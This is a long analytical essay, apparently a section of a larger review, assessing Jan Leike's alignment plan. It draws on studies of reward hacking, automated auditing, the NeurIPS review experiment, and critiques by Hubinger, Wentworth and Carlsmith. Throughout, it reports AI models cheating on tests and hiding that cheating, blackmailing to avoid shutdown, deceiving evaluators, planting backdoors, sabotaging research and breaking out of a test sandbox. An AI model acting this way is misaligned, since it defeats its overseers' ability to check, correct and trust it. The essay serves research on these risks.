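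The failure in agentic tasks counts against the hope that good feedback in one setting would carry over to the rest. It counts less against Leike's view, since he had said that developers must retrain on the new tasks with a reward they trust on those tasks. Chat ratings don't provide such a reward for agentic work, though more varied safety training comes closer.

Inoculation prompting can leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues used it while training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time, or 11.6% if GPT-4.1 itself had generated the training examples.

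Researchers outside Anthropic have had trouble reproducing the spread from cheating to general misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed Anthropic's method with four openly available models. After they chose harder coding tasks and improved the training, all four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, though not in every run. When the invented documents were the only source of the tricks, OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20b and 120b, didn't learn to cheat. Broad misalignment was inconsistent even in models that learned to cheat. One of the worst had an average failure rate of 12.8% across six tests, but 10.8 of those points came from a single test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it failed 65% of the time. A second training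 run with a different random seed gave 39% on the same test. In two of the four models, the invented documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so the cheating may not be the whole cause.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks without the documents, letting the models discover reward hacks themselves. Both models learned to cheat often, even on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Neither is immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may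 have been too weak or too limited to software.

In one experiment, researchers began telling the model partway through training that reward hacking was terrible and evil. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, because the model was still rewarded for it. A developer who retrains a model on a reward with the same loophole can expect the same result.

### Leike's verdict in January 2026

By January 2026 Leike led the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he wrote that it hadn't been obvious in 2022 that developers could keep language models aligned while greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. Some theories of misalignment predict that this is when models become agents, learn to pursue their own goals and start to deceive.

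The first heavily trained reasoning models worried Leike. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 frequently lied. xAI's Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. Most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception, most of which Anthropic trained away before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he said "didn't age well".

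Leike's main evidence for improvement was automated auditing. An AI investigator receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the model being tested misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved, and he rated GPT-5.2 on par with Opus 4.5. He called the measure very imperfect but the best Anthropic had, and said that other evaluations and users' impressions agreed with it.

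He also considered whether models were behaving well because they recognised the tests. When Anthropic removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of them and less misaligned. He concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

He thought the most important lesson was that simple interventions work very well. To reduce agentic misalignment, including the blackmail, his colleagues made some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model. The rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This is the best support his 2022 claim about "simple techniques" has had from a production model. But the team wrote its training data to fix a known problem and then measured that problem. The work on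 conditional misalignment shows that a model can pass such a test and still misbehave in settings nobody tried. He adds in a footnote to the essay that making behaviour worse is just as easy, and that an evil version of Claude would be pretty easy to make.

Leike named two unsolved problems. The first is how to align models whose actions people no longer understand. His current methods depend on people reading what models write. He compared aligning such models to improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. The second is hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on these, hadn't made much progress, and didn't really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

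He didn't think either had to be solved first. His plan was still to build a model that was as good at alignment research as his team and more trustworthy. He expected people to be able to read its work because it was in their own field. He said Claude had already taken over several tasks, including writing almost all research code. If research taste proved hard to train, he thought models could try many things and people could filter the results. He was more optimistic than ever, but warned that automated research might also speed up AI capabilities and leave little time.

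### Why other researchers were less reassured

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, runs alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published two months before Leike's essay, he agreed that most current models are pretty well aligned and that developers have already encountered inner misalignment, in models that behaved well for the wrong reasons. But he thinks they have encountered only the easy version, because today's misaligned models write out their bad reasoning, behave badly in the open and mistake invented scenarios for real ones. Developers can therefore see the problem and train it away.

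At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways inner alignment could be hard and gave his probability that each would be catastrophic.

- Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model. He had given this 5–10% and had since lowered it to 1–5%, because larger pretrained models still behave like predictors of text.
- Reinforcement learning might select a misaligned character from those the model learned in pretraining (10–15%).
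- Training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own (20–25%).

Developers keep running into the second, and Hubinger expects it to get worse. A weak model can convincingly imitate a villain from fiction but not a superintelligent AI. As models improve, training may start to favour characters based on the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned character like that would hide much better than a blackmailer would.

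Hubinger considered the third the most serious. A company might train an AI to run a business for years, a task that rewards gathering money and influence. Such an agent would have the motive Ngo described for looking aligned during training. Once it looked aligned, rewards based on results would no longer push against its real goals. He thought developers had barely begun this kind of training but were clearly moving towards it.

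Leike and Hubinger mostly agree about what happened in 2025, and both would have expected simple fixes to work on problems that people can see. They disagree about how much those successes show about an AI research assistant. Leike thinks people will be able to supervise a human-level AI researcher before the hard problem arrives. Hubinger called automating alignment research "a very good plan", but thought that aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of the hard parts. He wants researchers to deliberately create the long-term problem in small models and study it. Those experiments would be better evidence on the disagreement than another year of falling misalignment scores.

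A reader of Leike's essay objected to his confidence about fuzzy tasks, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose that protection. The reader also argued that fuzzy judgment can't be checked separately. A model that writes a codebase decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, so people would have to check nearly everything.

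Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. It rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for an automated researcher to take over the work, because honesty, monitoring and supervising many agents will need repeated experiments. It also offers some support for Leike, since it says alignment kept improving after models outgrew reliable human supervision, partly because developers can still use models to monitor one another. That monitoring would stop working if the models began to scheme.

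Other researchers found the same period more reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple (davidad), who had proposed a scoring function that covers every situation, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The post *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives what may be the best reason for such changes of mind. Judging from language models, the first AI to transform the economy could be quite stupid in many ways, and therefore useful before it is dangerous. The writer conceded in the comments that this reason weakens as reinforcement learning becomes more important.

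The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published an argument that challenges retraining itself, the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". It holds that an aligned AI will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment each time, as long as their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. If each modification has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the tests can't detect, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 modifications is about 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by changing their tests, as Leike wanted them to, and the writer doesn't think the hypothesis always holds.

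### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

The decision came eight months after Leike wrote that agentic misalignment in Claude had gone to essentially zero. The two results concern different companies and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. But GPT-6.1 Astra is a much newer model from a company whose alignment Leike had judged equal to Anthropic's. Improvement at one capability level evidently didn't guarantee alignment at the next. OpenAI's testing did find the fault before release. If a few hundred corrective examples had reliably removed it, the company would have had little reason to abandon its release date, although it may have wanted more time to check.

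### Have the remedy's three conditions held?

Leike's remedy required reliable evaluation, detection of distribution shift and, where mistakes are costly, safe exploration.

Evaluation has been reliable for misbehaviour that people can recognise and know how to provoke, which covers most of the successes above, but not for Leike's fuzzy tasks. Even for visible misbehaviour, a single score can mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after training on thirteen datasets. The overall misalignment rate was a reasonable guide to the size of the problem, but a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour, much as the UK institute's 12.8% average hid a 65% failure rate. The details may change, because the study used one training run per combination of model and dataset, and only one person checked the AI judge.

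The evidence on detecting distribution shift is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the activity of their "toxic persona" feature rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while scores on the misalignment tests were still 0%. Developers could use such a signal as an early warning that a model has changed. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared a model before and after a short round of training. Detecting that the model's situation has changed may be harder. A question about a fishing trip was a new kind of task for the model trained on recipes, but few developers would treat it as one.

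Safe exploration has held up least well. In every successful repair described here, researchers let the model misbehave in a test and then corrected it, which is reasonable when the test is sealed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leike's January essay doesn't discuss how a model could avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations before anyone has retrained it. OpenAI avoided the question with GPT-6.1 Astra by not releasing the model.

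## Is alignment research easier to check than to produce?

Leike's remedy for misaligned goals requires people to judge what a system does, and his AI research assistant requires them to judge its research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argued that they could, because "evaluation is easier than generation". If this holds for alignment research, researchers can leave most of the code, papers and proposals to AI and spend their time deciding which to trust. People with AI assistants would also have an advantage when judging the work of an equally capable AI, because judging the work is easier than producing it. Recursive reward modeling (RRM) depends on that advantage.

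### Where Leike saw the principle at work

Leike's most exact examples came from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, and P is the class it can quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that finding some answers is much harder than checking them. One such problem is to determine whether any setting of a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a set of conditions. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30, but one pass through the conditions is enough to confirm that a given setting works.

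Leike also noted that football spectators can tell who is winning, although few of them could play at that level, and that buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. He added that employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If employers learned nothing from these assessments, he argued, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped assessments would outcompete the rest.

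He also gave the example of nutritional supplements, whose quality buyers can't check without expensive laboratory equipment. They can only take the product and see how they feel, and low-quality supplements often flood the market. A seller gains little from improvements that customers can't detect, and an AI trained on reviewers' approval might likewise gain little from improvements that reviewers can't detect.

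### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

Leike's closest comparison for alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Reviewing committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he considered impressive for so little effort.

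The figure comes from an experiment that the organisers ran on their own conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) described it in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. Of these papers, 882 were still under review when authors received their first reviews. The published totals imply this split:

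| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The committees agreed on 679 papers, which is 77%, but 580 of those were papers that both rejected. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would also agree fairly often:

chance agreement = 0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 64.9%

The two committees accepted the same 99 papers, where chance would give about 45. That is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

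Leike also wrote that committees agreed 94% of the time on which papers to choose for talks and "spotlights", the conference's most prominent slots. Chance explains nearly all of that agreement. One committee chose 29 papers for these slots and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They agreed on about 94.6% of all 882 papers because both left out almost all of them, and random choices would have agreed on about 94.1%.

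He compared these rates with the 70–80% agreement between the people who labelled answers for OpenAI. Two labellers choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, so 70–80% is 40–60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By this measure, the labellers agreed more than the conference committees did.

Some of the committees' disagreement was harmless. The disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting papers that committees had marked as close calls. In the organisers' survey of committee members about the disputed papers, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw, that the other had missed. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher score, which may have increased the disagreement.

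Other evidence is consistent with the 2021 result. In a 2014 version of the experiment, committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews for ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, and its simulation of two committees closely matched the 2021 figure. A post on ML@CMU, a Carnegie Mellon University blog, reported that even co-authors disagree about the quality of their papers, and suggested that the question of quality may have "no objective right answer".

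The experiment therefore supports a modest version of Leike's claim, that reviewers can learn something about 1,000 hours of work from 12 hours of reading. It measured whether committees like the same papers, not whether the papers are correct. It gives less support to his idea of taking the best of 1,000,000 alignment ideas, because committees agreed least where they were most selective. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the organisers' fuller analysis, estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Beygelzimer and colleagues expected a much more selective conference to be significantly more arbitrary.

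### Work that is harder to check than to make

Leike acknowledged exceptions to the principle. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling from the encrypted data that it was a dog is very difficult. In both cases, the maker knows something that the checker doesn't.

An AI that hides a flaw on purpose has the same advantage. Leike pointed out that people can plant a back door in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick could read training code written by a malicious AI and miss the back door. He also mentioned programs that play the board game Go better than any person but still lose to simple exploits.

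Leike was unsure whether checking code is still easier than writing it when reviewers can't run it. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains an attack may have to avoid running it. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, any nontrivial question about its behavior. Leike thought it might be easier to rewrite suspect code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it.

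John Wentworth went further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that computer scientists' intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

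A commenter replied that reviewers don't have to accept every program. If they ask for one that stops and can't understand the one they receive, they can reject it and ask for another. Some websites similarly have users write in a restricted format such as Markdown, because it is hard to verify that ordinary HTML is harmless. Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't rigorously evaluate works the same way.

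The rule is weaker against work that looks easy to check but isn't. Another participant argued that an adversary would search for cases that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it, and that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. The first commenter answered that nobody could write papers either if a single error meant death, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegation. As a test, the commenter asked critics to find a software vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. In a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

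That is good evidence for the AI reviewers in RRM, whose job is to point out flaws. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that no others remain. Someone in the discussion described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. Each step is easy to check, but people can't tell from the loop when the code is safe to use.

### Does optimising for approval produce good research?

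Wentworth made the most direct attack on Leike's claim in April 2022, in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Applying Goodhart's law to research, he wrote that training an AI to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer "will also automatically incentivize strategies which fool the human reviewer". He argued that evaluation isn't easier than generation as long as reviewers make mistakes.

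Paul Christiano thought it very unclear how serious the problem was, because it depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even without formal statements to check. In other fields, everything rests on complicated judgments, and searching for clever arguments doesn't help much. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle and thought the answer would vary between its strands.

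Wentworth agreed that fields differ and attributed this to how precisely they define what they study. Mathematics and physics have precise definitions, he argued, and people in those fields find evaluation hard where such definitions are missing. Alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano replied that people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one. He thought Wentworth had shown that recognition isn't trivial, but not that it is as hard as generation.

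Wentworth later came to see this as the root of most of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he wrote that if he assumed solutions are generally easy to verify, his other views about AI became mostly like Christiano's.

### Counting the proposals that look good

Another participant in the 2022 discussion tried to put the worry into numbers. Imagine every proposal as a string of 10,000 bits. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings, perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would actually work. If an AI picked at random from the promising ones, its chance of picking one that works would be

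2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100, or about 1 in 10^30

Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the AI would need 100 more bits of selection towards truth. Stricter selection for looking good can't supply them, because every candidate already looks good. The participant thought developers might still be able to get those bits another way.

Someone asked whether all 2^200 proposals would survive a week of study by an expert such as Christiano. The reply was that more time would shrink the number, perhaps from 2^300 after the quick judgments used in training to 2^250 after a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. On those invented figures, even five years of study would leave about 10^15 proposals that look good for every one that works.

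A critic objected that the same count applies to people. Almost every persuasive document a person could write about alignment is wrong, yet people sometimes write good ones because they don't choose at random. The argument would also imply that checking is no easier than producing until a reviewer is nearly perfect, which the critic found obviously wrong. The critic accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but argued that doing good work quickly becomes the easier option if the review is long and equally well-informed critics are pointing out holes.

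The critic seems right that the number of bad proposals matters less than how the AI arrives at one. But the argument's defenders had a reasonable answer. People can observe their own thinking, and colleagues can often follow it, so their trust in a proposal can rest on how it came about as well as how it reads. An AI may reason very differently from people, and may find it easier to fake reasoning that people can follow than to actually reason that way.

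Leike thought that if evaluation is no easier than generation, human researchers have a problem too, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution, and every developer would have to find its own. Some commenters thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily by informal arguments with hidden flaws. One gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard that nobody has proved secure. The commenter guessed that designing it took roughly a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Another noted that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking secure without being secure.

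One suggestion was to train the assistant to imitate existing alignment research instead of training it on reviewers' ratings. Its proposals would then be no more deceptive than the ones people already read. This would avoid much of Wentworth's objection, but an assistant trained this way would struggle to surpass the researchers it imitates.

### The claim that Leike gave up

Leike replied in the same discussion by separating two versions of his claim. In the strong version, people can always tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least will never accept a bad one. Wrongly rejecting a good proposal does much less harm, because developers can use more computing power to generate others. If the strong version were true, RLHF alone should be enough to train the first research assistant. Leike thought it "unlikely to be true", though he wasn't certain that it would be false for the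 first useful systems.

His weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. He was "pretty optimistic" that this would be enough to supervise research beyond human ability.

A hypothetical example shows why unassisted reviewers may not be good enough. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 proposals, of which 1 in 1,000 is right, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and only 1% of the wrong ones. These reviewers would be much better than the NeurIPS committees seem to have been, but they would still accept about 999 wrong proposals along with 90 right ones.

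| Review | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| A second, independent review | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| A second review with the same blind spots | 90 | 899 | 9% |

After one review, about 11 of every 12 accepted proposals are wrong because so many were wrong to begin with. A second review with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes removes nearly all of the wrong ones and loses only nine good proposals. In the last row, the second reviewer accepts every right proposal that the first accepted, but also misses 90% of the flaws that the first missed. This second review is almost useless, even though the reviewer is as accurate as the first when working alone.

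The AI assistants in recursive reward modeling are meant to provide something like independent review, but they may share the blind spots of the AI whose work they check.

The 1% rate of accepting wrong proposals will also probably rise if developers train the AI on reviewers' verdicts. If it rises to 5%, only about 2% of proposals accepted after one review are right, and only about 24% of those accepted after two independent reviews. Wen and colleagues measured a rise of this kind in 2024, when RLHF made models better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

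### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

Some critics doubted that assistants could help on every task. The obfuscated arguments problem, which first arose in work on debate, is that a dishonest AI can make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and an honest AI may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

The standard example is a debater who falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The obvious way to refute this is to name a divisor, which might take longer than anyone can wait. But there are quick tests that don't look for divisors. If a number p greater than 2 is prime, then 2^(p−1) always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 91, the calculation is

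2^90 mod 91 = 64

So 91 can't be prime, and the calculation shows this without revealing that 91 = 7 × 13.

Leike replied that RRM could handle this example. An assistant could explain to people how such tests work, and they could then accept a test result as sufficient evidence. He admitted that other tasks might have no such test. He also pointed out that the objection was aimed at debate and at the version of iterated amplification in which a model copies how people break down questions, which relies much less than RRM on evaluation being easier than generation. But the problem still applies to RRM, because Leike agreed that it won't work well on tasks where evaluation isn't easier. That was why he needed evaluation to be easier than generation in alignment research.

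### Knowledge that a model can't pass on

Leike illustrated the problem of latent knowledge with a scenario in which an AI predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain its predictions. The AI designs a drug, and an equally capable assistant can't explain the drug either. People therefore can't tell whether it is safe without testing it on patients, and the trials wouldn't detect side effects that take very long to appear. People with assistants are then no better at evaluating drugs than the AI is at designing them. Leike accepted that RRM wouldn't work well here unless people could safely learn from results in the real world.

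He replied that he would reject work that lacks evidence, just as he would reject code that relies on a number not proven to be prime. People would then have to do such tasks themselves until someone invents another alignment technique. He doubted that this would happen often, because his team had measured only a small gap between the flaws its models could detect and those they pointed out. He also hoped that, if a recent paper's result held up, researchers could read a model's beliefs directly from its internal activity.

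The rule works when everyone can see that evidence is missing, as in the drug example. It protects less when a proposal comes with convincing evidence but the model knows of a problem nobody thinks to ask about. Researchers could also lose more by rejecting unexplained work in alignment than in programming. They would very much like to know whether a new model is deceiving them, and an AI might have reliable intuitions about this that it can't justify.

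### The problem with philosophy

Wei Dai, who often writes about the philosophical side of alignment, raised another problem in the discussion of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*. Some alignment questions are philosophical, such as what it means to help a user whose goals are confused, or which computations are conscious. If AI does the rest of the research, these questions will delay progress unless AI can answer them too.

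Dai worried that AI might not be good enough at philosophy in time, or that it might change the direction of human thought for the worse by producing arguments that people accept but would have rejected if left to themselves. He thought people were very prone to accepting bad philosophical ideas but had some mysterious way of making progress together over the long run, which AI could disrupt.

Leike partly agreed. He was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and he wasn't sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it. He could easily imagine "a highly charismatic AI-written manifesto" that is persuasive and very difficult to refute. It is much harder to be this persuasive and difficult to refute with claims about mathematics, algorithms or data.

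But he doubted that people need to solve many new philosophical problems to prevent the most serious misalignment. He thought models would acquire much of rationality, decision theory and game theory anyway, and that questions about which beings deserve moral consideration could wait for a while.

Dai still thought that even a short list could be a big problem, and he expected AI systems or people to start making persuasive arguments for AI rights fairly soon, whether or not researchers were ready. He asked Leike how likely it was that automated philosophy would appear to work but fail. He also suggested that developers train AI on every kind of reasoning in parallel, so that they would get an early warning if philosophy lagged behind. Parallel training would help with the first outcome he feared, but not much with the second, because an AI that is very good at persuading people wouldn't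 appear to be lagging.

### Which alignment research can people check?

Leike and Christiano both noticed that some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith based an essay on this difference. The essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, is about how to automate alignment research safely.

Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on tests. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret results and choose useful experiments, but can test their interpretations by making predictions. He called alignment research of this kind empirical. Conceptual research includes threat models, overall strategies and theories of agency that nobody can yet test. People evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing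 about it, which doesn't produce an answer that everyone can see is correct.

Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about checking empirical work, because scientists have a strong record of reaching agreement when they can run experiments or check mathematics. Philosophers and political thinkers have a much weaker record. Leike similarly wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress. By Carlsmith's classification, the 2018 paper in which Leike and his colleagues proposed RRM was itself conceptual research. Researchers could test the idea only once models were good enough to criticise summaries and code.

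Carlsmith also distinguished between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Readers of a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do honest research. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they have to rely more on judging the work itself, which is hardest for conceptual research. He proposed learning more about the process by studying how AI systems behave in situations that people can check and by examining their internal workings.

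Carlsmith's plan was to automate empirical research first and then use it to improve how people judge other research. Automated researchers could run many experiments on AI-assisted evaluation and interpretability, and the results would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual questions. He was cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP wouldn't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. This makes Leike's plan more plausible than if the first assistant had to be good at everything, although Carlsmith expected that people would need conceptual work later to reach safe superintelligence.

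The way developers train AI probably favours the same order. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve have become especially important now that reinforcement learning works in a general sense. AI should therefore improve fastest at research people can already check. Carlsmith thought companies would also work hard on evaluating less clear-cut tasks, because they want AI to do science and business planning. But he warned that that work might come too late to help with alignment.

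The evidence so far fits his division. In 2024, OpenAI's critic models found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but people can usually confirm a bug. Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, though he still expected that people could filter an AI's alignment research because it would be in their own field. The NeurIPS committees were also reading work in their own field, but agreed only moderately about which papers to accept.

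Carlsmith set aside deliberate deception for most of his argument and became much more cautious when he considered it. If an AI might be sabotaging its research, people can no longer rely on what they know about its behaviour, so he would at first use it only for work they can check very thoroughly. That mostly rules out conceptual research. It also creates a difficulty for the last step of Leike's plan, because Carlsmith regarded the case for trusting an alignment MVP as partly conceptual. Experiments can supply most of the evidence, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence justifies trusting the system.

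## Could trial and error keep alignment ahead of AI capabilities?

Leike's team mostly did research it could test, partly on principle. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he complained that people doing conceptual alignment work can't tell whether they are making progress, or how much. He thought many problems become much easier to solve once researchers have a system that works, even if only barely, and a rough measure of whether a change improves it. They can then make small changes, measure the results and keep what helps.

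He compared this to training a neural network, in which the system is the network and the measure gives the direction of each small adjustment. He wrote that his team hadn't yet reached this point with aligning AGI, but had with several smaller problems on the way.

### What the team could measure

The team could train versions of InstructGPT on different mixtures of data, or by different methods, and have people rate their answers to customers' prompts to see which version they preferred. It did the same with ChatGPT in conversation. For safety measures, it looked at how much time and effort people or other models needed to provoke a failure.

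Researchers could compare kinds of assistance by planting flaws, as in the 2022 study of written criticism, and measuring how quickly and accurately people judged, as long as the people and the model stayed the same. Another measure was the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between the flaws a model detects and those it reports. Leike hoped alignment researchers' preferences would also show how useful the research assistant was becoming.

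He acknowledged that preference ratings missed unsafe answers, and he expected models to learn at some point to fool the people rating them. He wrote that the current metrics "definitely won't be able to track progress all the way" to a permanent solution. He also thought early success proved little, because "if we do win on easy mode, we might still fail on hard mode". He wanted developers to show that each new system was sufficiently aligned, instead of leaving doubters to show that something had changed.

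Leike's method therefore depends on noticing when a measure has stopped working. In the thread under Rob Bensinger's post, a reader answering the December 2022 challenge to critics thought deceptive systems would make this impossible. If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to pass a test, passing it is no evidence either way. The argument is strong for a system that can recognise every test, but it doesn't apply to the systems Leike had in 2022, and he hoped to get useful research before that changed.

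### Problems that ordinary feedback doesn't show

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is a general criticism of this approach. He agreed that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment, people will probably survive, so he thought anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. The best-known of these are a sudden jump in capabilities and a deceptive model, but he put more weight on some less dramatic ones.

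Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon remove the messages but leave the errors, so the software fails silently. Wentworth thought RLHF has the same flaw, because it rewards a model both for fixing problems and for hiding them where people tend not to look. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. This doesn't require great intelligence, only training that selects for whatever gets past the observer.

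OpenAI later saw a close match to Wentworth's example in the model that stopped writing about its cheating but kept cheating. The researchers could tell only because they had another way to detect the cheating, which Wentworth's executive lacked.

Trial and error can also fail when people don't know what to ask. Suppose someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, and the design works. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be made into a bomb, and testing the generator doesn't prompt anyone to. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, and no laboratory test could have shown it.

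An AI adviser might suggest the missing question, but people would still have to judge its advice. Wentworth described a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets the enemy see from afar, the lord knows too little to tell who is right. He could test the claim by mixing the powder himself, but he would have to follow the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

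Wentworth's last point came from Christiano, who had written that trial and error can teach an AI to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. Persuasion is easy to measure over a short time, while helping Bob requires understanding what would be good for him. Wentworth argued that people in most fields know roughly what they want, but that in alignment, working out what they want is a large part of the problem.

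### How many attempts do people get?

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that he had treated iteration as something that either works or fails. If iteration can be more or less effective, the commenter argued, research on techniques like RLHF might move people from narrowly failing to narrowly succeeding.

Wentworth answered that companies iterate even without alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers file bugs, and the company trains the model to fix the problem. He thought it very unlikely that this process would fall short by just enough for extra RLHF research to make up the difference. He put the chance that iteration fails to align AGI close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Christiano, whom Wentworth quoted at length, was much less pessimistic.

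The history of RLHF complicates Wentworth's argument. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on Atari games years before OpenAI had customers to please, so ordinary commercial development started with a method that came from safety researchers. Perhaps companies would have invented something similar, but they might have done so later and had less time to find its faults.

Another commenter improved the argument by basing it on irreversible mistakes instead of sudden progress. Iteration may find a solution eventually, but people get only a limited number of attempts before one does permanent damage. If AI progresses abruptly, that number may be zero. Slow progress allows more attempts, but not all at the same problem, because the problem changes as systems become more capable. Wentworth agreed.

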